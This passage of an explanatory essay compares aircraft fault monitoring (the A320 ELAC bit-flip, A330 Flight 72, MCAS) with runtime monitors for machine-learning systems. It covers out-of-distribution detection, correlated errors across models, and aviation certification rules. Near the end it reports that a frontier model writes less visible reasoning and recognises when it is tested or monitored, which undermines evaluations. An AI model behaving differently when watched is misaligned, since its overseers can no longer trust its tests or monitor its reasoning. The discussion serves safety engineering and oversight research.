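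The length of the pitch-down is a weak clue. If the ELAC recalculates a value 25 times a second, as the A330's computers did with angle of attack, a flip in that value lasts at most 0.04 seconds, which is hardly long enough to move an elevator. A stored condition can stay wrong until something resets it, which better fits a pitch-down of four to five seconds, although a poorly managed switchover between the ELACs could also explain it.

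Airbus's list of affected aircraft includes every A320neo-family aircraft with L104, but older models only if they have upturned wingtips or an enhanced load alleviation function, through which the ELAC helps reduce wing loads. Older aircraft with neither feature could keep L104. Airbus has not publicly explained the distinction. The vulnerable code may run only on the listed aircraft, or the same elevator movement may be more dangerous for their structure.

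The most useful evidence is also unpublished. NTSB investigators watched the examination of both ELACs at Thales, which developed them, but the preliminary report does not include the results, how far the elevators moved, or what the two channels calculated. Daniels noted in May 2026 that the NTSB was still investigating and that Airbus had released nothing further.

If Airbus is right about the corruption, every sensor on Flight 1230 may have been working correctly. A third or fourth angle-of-attack vane would have made no difference, because voting checks data as it enters the computer. To catch this fault, a monitor has to compare the computer's output command with a calculation that does not use the corrupted data.

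### A solar flare or a cosmic ray

No one has published direct evidence that a particle hit ELAC 2. According to SIDC, Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out all but a single-event upset. This is reasonable evidence, but it depends on Airbus having considered every possible cause. Airbus's safety assessment for the A330, for example, listed only one way for false angle-of-attack data to cause a pitch-down and missed another. A flipped bit is hard to confirm afterwards because it normally leaves no damage. The ATSB considered a particle strike as a possible trigger for the ADIRU's fault on Flight 72 but could not confirm it.

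Even if a particle was responsible, it probably did not come from a solar flare. Ryden and Dyer (2025), who study the effects of space weather at the University of Surrey, found in *Expert comment* that radiation along the aircraft's route was normal that day, and called Airbus's reference to "intense" solar radiation "somewhat puzzling". The large storm came on 11 November, twelve days after the flight. SIDC also found no burst of solar protons on 30 October and considered a cosmic ray from outside the solar system the most plausible cause. Dyer makes the same case in Space.com's *Struck by a cosmic ray*.

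Airbus's wording does not strictly contradict this. Airbus described a risk to the fleet, saying solar radiation could corrupt the data and L104 was vulnerable to solar flares. It did not say a flare had hit Flight 1230, although many readers understood it that way.

Such a weakness would also most likely appear on a quiet day, because most bit flips come from normal cosmic radiation. A storm that raises radiation to ten times its normal level for three hours adds as many flips as 27 ordinary hours, while aircraft spend thousands of hours a year exposed to normal levels. The calm conditions on 30 October are therefore good evidence against a flare, but not against normal cosmic radiation as the cause.

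Solar storms matter because they affect many computers at once. Ryden and Dyer describe a storm in 1956 that was 100 times as intense as the one in November 2025, which would mean roughly 1,000 times the normal radiation at cruising altitude. If bit flips occur independently in an ELAC's two channels, the chance that both have one within the same second rises with the square of the radiation level, so it would be about a million times the normal chance.

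Two random bit flips would seldom produce the same wrong command, so the comparison between channels would still catch most of the resulting errors. But each time it caught one, the aircraft would lose an ELAC, at least until the crew could reset it, and the other ELAC would be exposed to the same storm. Ryden and Dyer, who have contributed to the avionics standards for radiation, say the standards do not yet deal adequately with such storms.

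## 2018–2026: monitors of learned systems and inputs their designers did not expect

An angle-of-attack reading is a single number, and engineers know roughly what it should be at any point in a flight. A neural network that finds the runway in a camera image takes in millions of numbers at once, and nobody can write down which combinations are normal. Developers train such learned systems on examples, and when an input is unlike the training data (an out-of-distribution input), the system may still give a confident but wrong answer.

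A runtime monitor watches a system in operation and raises an alarm or hands over control when something looks wrong. For a learned system, the monitor typically scores how unusual each input is. Developers run it on normal data and set the alarm threshold to accept a chosen share of that data, often 95%. They can set the threshold without any examples of abnormal inputs, but then they don't know how many such inputs the monitor will catch.

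### The price of a 5% false-alarm rate

At 10 inputs a second, a monitor that rejects 5% of normal inputs raises 1,800 false alarms an hour. A confirmation time like the A330's could reduce that number. If the monitor had to reject ten inputs in a row before raising an alarm, and each normal input independently had a 5% chance of being rejected, it would raise a false alarm about once in 300 million hours.

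Successive camera images are far from independent, however. If low sun on a wet runway makes one image look unusual, the glare is still there a tenth of a second later. Suppose that after one false alarm, the next input has a 90% chance of causing another. The 1,800 alarms then come in about 180 bursts averaging ten inputs each, and 39% of the bursts last ten or more. A monitor that waits for ten alarms in a row therefore still raises about 70 false alarms an hour, and it misses any fault shorter than a second, as the A330's vote missed the spikes on Flight 72.

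Developers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the monitor then misses more abnormal inputs. Suppose the scores of normal inputs form a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and those of abnormal inputs form the same curve around 3. With a threshold of 1.64, the monitor accepts 95% of the normal inputs and catches 91% of the abnormal ones. To get one false alarm in 1,000 hours, developers would have to raise the threshold to about 5.4, where the monitor catches fewer than 1% of the abnormal inputs. A better score would separate the two curves further, and much of the research on these monitors has aimed to find one.

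### Why a likely image can still be abnormal

A monitor could score images by their probability, using a generative model that learns to estimate how likely any image is, and reject the unlikely ones. Nalisnick and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* Models they trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles rated photographs of house numbers as more likely than new photographs of animals and vehicles. A monitor using this score would have accepted house numbers more readily than the images it was supposed to accept.

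A biased coin shows how this can happen. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, which is about 10⁷⁰ times as likely as any particular sequence with 600 heads. But so many sequences have around 600 heads that the tosses will almost always produce one of them, and 1,000 heads in a row would be very good evidence that someone had swapped the coin. Images of house numbers are plainer than most photographs, so they may be the image equivalent of a long run of heads.

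Li, Lu and colleagues give an even simpler example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025). Normal values follow a bell curve around 0, and abnormal values follow an identical curve around 2. A model that describes the normal values perfectly rates a value as more unusual the further it is from 0. Given one normal and one abnormal value, it picks the abnormal one about 85% of the time. A model that wrongly places the normal values far below 0 does better, at 92%, because it picks the larger value. The best test therefore depends on what the abnormal data looks like, which a designer preparing for unexpected inputs does not know.

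### Asking a classifier about things it has never seen

Many detectors reuse the classifier they are meant to protect. Some raise an alarm if the classifier gives no label a high probability. Others raise an alarm if an image's features, the numbers the classifier calculates just before it chooses a label, are far from those of the training images.

Li and colleagues argue that both approaches measure the wrong thing. Training a network to tell cats from dogs doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes either from an aeroplane. If an aeroplane has the features the network uses to tell cats from dogs, the network can label it with high confidence. An ordinary photograph that contains two labelled objects, however, makes the network uncertain.

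Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers with several uncertainty scores, setting each threshold to accept 95% of normal images. On average, more than 60% of the foreign images also got through. If one input in 1,000 is foreign, a monitor like this would raise about 5,000 false alarms and at most 40 real ones for every 100,000 inputs, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real.

Feature-based detection also did badly when the foreign images resembled the normal ones. The researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and used a feature-based detector to pick out dogs. Given one familiar image and one dog, the detector would rank the dog as more unusual only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A confirmation time doesn't help with such errors, because a network that confuses a dog with a cat will probably do so in every frame, and the monitor will never reach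 ten alarms.

A better formula might still extract the right information from the features, so the researchers measured how much information was there. They trained a simple classifier on examples of both normal and foreign features, although a real monitor would have no examples of the inputs its designers did not expect. Even this classifier could not separate the two groups completely. With the largest network they tested, which was trained on internet-scale data, its error on the hardest images was still above 5%.

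The problem also affects language models. One was 96.3% accurate at judging whether a sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, when tested on the kind of data it was trained on. Filtering by its uncertainty scores at the 95% threshold still let through more than nine in ten examples from each of two other text collections.

A reasonable objection to judging monitors by how well they detect unfamiliar inputs is that such inputs do no harm if the system handles them correctly. Guérin and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argued that a monitor should catch the system's wrong answers, whether or not the inputs are familiar. In their experiments, very good scores at detecting unfamiliar inputs could give a false impression of safety and did not identify the monitor that was best at catching errors.

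Suppose a system gets 50 of 900 familiar inputs wrong and 40 of 100 unfamiliar inputs wrong. A detector that rejects all the unfamiliar inputs and none of the familiar ones has a detection score of 100%. It prevents 40 errors but also discards 60 correct answers, and the 50 errors on familiar inputs remain.

How far the objection applies to Li and colleagues' results depends on the type of unfamiliar input. Many of the misses may be harmless if the inputs are blurred pictures of known objects. But if the network has no label for an object, every answer it can give is wrong, so every miss is an error.

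### Results in the detectors' favour

Detectors have improved, in some cases substantially. Li and colleagues found that larger networks and broader training generally made unfamiliar images easier to detect, because the networks learned more features that could distinguish them. They also tested outlier exposure, in which developers train the network to be uncertain about a collection of foreign images. This improved detection on most tests with new kinds of object.

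Training on the outlier collection did not help with handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs in that collection. It also made the network worse at its main task when images were merely noisy or distorted, as they can be when an aircraft lands in haze. Accuracy on such images fell by more than 10% because the training had lowered the network's confidence on anything slightly unusual.

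A more direct method is to add a label for "anything else". The researchers tried this with a network that had to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The network correctly put bottles and cans in that category but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

*Expecting The Unexpected* (2023) had reached a similar result two years earlier with a wider range of anomalies. It divides these into five types and compares how recent detectors perform on each. The detectors did well on new kinds of object, which most research had concentrated on, but inconsistently on the other types. Combining several detectors' scores gave steadier results across all five, although the combination can only use signals that the individual detectors pick up.

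A detector for unexpected inputs can be worth having, particularly where developers can collect realistic examples of what might go wrong. A landing system's developers can photograph closed runways, construction vehicles and snow, but tests using those photographs provide evidence only about those conditions. The supplier's failure analysis for the A330's ADIRU had the same limitation.

Developers can estimate how well a detector handles a type of anomaly that nobody has listed by leaving out one known type at a time during tuning, then testing the detector on that type. Catching 19 of 20 types in such tests is encouraging, but all 20 are types that somebody thought of. The hamsters show how much the detector's performance on a missing type depends on whether that type resembles the ones used for tuning.

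### Voting among models

Redundancy helps less when models share errors. Suppose three models are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, two or more are wrong together only 2.8% of the time, so a majority vote removes most of the errors. If half of each model's errors instead come from inputs that mislead all three, the vote can't remove those shared errors and is wrong up to 5.8% of the time.

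Evidence suggests that different language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time.

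Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to make more similar mistakes. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This may be partly because good models have already eliminated the easy errors, so the remaining ones may come from misleading questions or mistakes in the answer key. But a system that votes among models still has to deal with misleading questions.

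Buying models from three companies therefore provides less protection than it appears to, much as two angle-of-attack vanes of the same design can freeze at the same moment. A vote can still improve average accuracy, but a safety case that multiplied the three error rates together would be badly wrong. Three independent models, each with a 10% error rate, would all fail together on one input in 1,000, but the models in the example above do so on about one in 20.

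The same reasoning applies when one model monitors another. If both accept the same faulty argument, the monitor will pass it as valid. Engineers could reduce this risk by giving the monitor different information, such as the result of running a program as well as the program's text. This resembles checking an angle-of-attack vane against pitch and flight path, and it seems more promising than adding another model that reads the same text.

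### Failures that no single output reveals

A monitor that examines one output at a time can miss a failure that appears only across many outputs. Suppose a language model completes 50% of its programming tasks on most subjects but only 40% on one subject, and nobody expected a difference. A single failed task on that subject is almost no evidence of a problem, because the model fails half the time on the others. If the tasks are independent, an engineer would need about 400 tasks on that subject and 400 on the others to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

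The engineer also has to guess which difference to test. Comparing programming languages, task lengths or times of day might reveal nothing. Airbus's review after Flight 72 was easier because the company already knew about the spikes.

Another approach is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra relies less on written reasoning than earlier models did, according to Transformer, a newsletter on AI. This leaves a monitor with less data to check, as when a sensor reports less often. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was "deeply worried" by the trend and said this kind of monitoring currently has no good substitute.

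Unlike a vane, GPT-6 Astra can also recognise when someone is testing or monitoring it, so good behaviour in a test may not show how it behaves at other times. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to the model, concluded that this ability made its tests of the model less useful.

### What aviation rules ask for

Airliners do not yet use learned systems for anything like the A330's stall protection, and the rules regulators are drafting would keep it that way for now. Aviation standards give software a design assurance level based on how much harm its failure could do, from A (catastrophic) and B (hazardous) down to E (no effect on safety). Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA will at first accept learned components only if they contain no level A or B items.

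The FAA has started with an even less critical function. It worked with Collins Aerospace, which also makes the 737 MAX's angle-of-attack sensors, on a small neural network that suggests the best cruising altitude. The network is a level D function, and pilots decide whether to follow its advice. EASA is writing general rules before it approves many applications, while the FAA settles new questions case by case and expects broader standards to follow.

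On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposal for rules on trustworthy AI, which covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and by 10 September EASA had yet to respond to them, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released a draft extending its technical guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with no human present, and took comments until 12 August.

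The central idea in monitoring learned components is the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a component is designed to work. These might include a range of altitudes, certain hours of daylight, the weather and a permitted area. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German aerospace centre DLR, read the certification guidance as requiring a system to monitor these conditions during operation and check that they match the training data.

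Such checks take little computation and are easy to explain, but like any range check, they can pass an input that the system was not trained to handle. A landing system might accept flights between 10 am and 2 pm, in clear weather, below 1,000 feet. A flight could meet all those limits and still approach a runway that has been repainted for a film shoot and looks unlike anything in the training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with landing by camera, describes this mismatch between limits on the aircraft's operation and the limits of the data. It also notes that engineers often choose machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating conditions, which makes such limits hard to set.

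In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) went beyond fixed limits and suggested asking companies how they will detect declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour once a system is in service. It also suggested asking whether the human's expected role is realistic in abnormal operations, and warned that simply putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. It would have been worth asking that question about Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise a false MCAS activation within seconds.

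Industry is writing a more detailed standard, ARP6983/ED-324, through the standards bodies SAE International in the US and EUROCAE in Europe. According to their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the draft covers models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service, and only up to level C. A first ballot produced about 1,800 comments. The committee was aiming for June 2026, but its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft in late October, with a target of 31 December 2026. Guidance on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

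The level C limit is sensible, but it depends on someone correctly judging the consequences of a failure. Boeing classified a false MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which corresponds to level C.

ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which the standards body still lists as active, offers run-time assurance as an alternative to proving in advance that a complex function is safe. The complex function flies the aircraft while a simpler monitor checks whether it is about to cross a safety boundary. If so, the monitor hands control to a backup function that engineers can verify by conventional means.

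With this approach, the monitor only has to check whether the aircraft is too low, too slow or too close to a stall. This avoids the hardest problem in the experiments above, which was judging whether an image is unfamiliar. The boundary needs a margin because switching takes time. If the angle of attack can rise by 5° a second and the backup needs half a second to take effect, the monitor has to act at least 2.5° before the real limit.

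But the monitor depends on accurate measurements. The A330's stall protection already had much the same structure, with the pilot in place of the complex function, and on Flight 72 a false angle of attack caused it to take over. ASTM's scope includes requirements for determining the boundaries, the monitor's coverage, and design assurance of the run-time components themselves. Those requirements matter more in this design than in most, because a false alarm hands control of a healthy aircraft to the backup.

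### Where the comparison with aircraft fails

Engineers can check an angle-of-attack reading by calculating the true value from other measurements. Many learned systems produce answers that can't be checked this way. No equation relates the pixels in an image to whether it contains a pedestrian, and no instrument measures how well a language model could have done a task. But some tasks do allow independent checks. A system that finds a runway by camera can compare its position with satellite navigation, and a computer can check a formal proof regardless of what wrote it.

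Learned systems also lack a useful parts list. An analyst can ask what happens when a vane sticks or a resolver breaks, because each has its own function and a limited number of ways to fail. A network has millions or billions of numerical weights, and few have a function that anyone can name. The usual measures of test coverage are uninformative for a related reason. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. A failure modes and effects analysis can still treat the whole network as one part with the failure mode "wrong output", but that gives as little information about timing as the ADIRU supplier's "indeterminate output" did.

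A failure rate per flight hour is useful for vanes and circuits because they wear out or break at random. It is harder to apply to a fixed neural network, which doesn't wear out and whose errors depend on its inputs. Suppose a network misreads one image in a million in clear weather and one in 100 in fog. If 1% of its images show fog, it misreads about one in 10,000 overall. If an airline moves the aircraft to a route where 20% show fog, the same software misreads about one in 500.

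SAE International and EUROCAE accept part of this point. Their slides describe a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, but they also treat safety as a matter of performance and acceptable error. Both descriptions can be true, but the second depends on an error rate measured in testing, which applies only to the mix of inputs tested.

Conventional software, like a neural network, can fail on particular inputs without any part wearing out. The gap in the A330's algorithm did harm only when an ADIRU sent a certain pattern of spikes. Airbus's engineers, however, could read the algorithm afterwards and remove the step that caused the error. Developers who find an error in a neural network can add examples and retrain the network, but they cannot point to the line of code that caused the error, and they have to test the new network for mistakes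 that the old one did not make.
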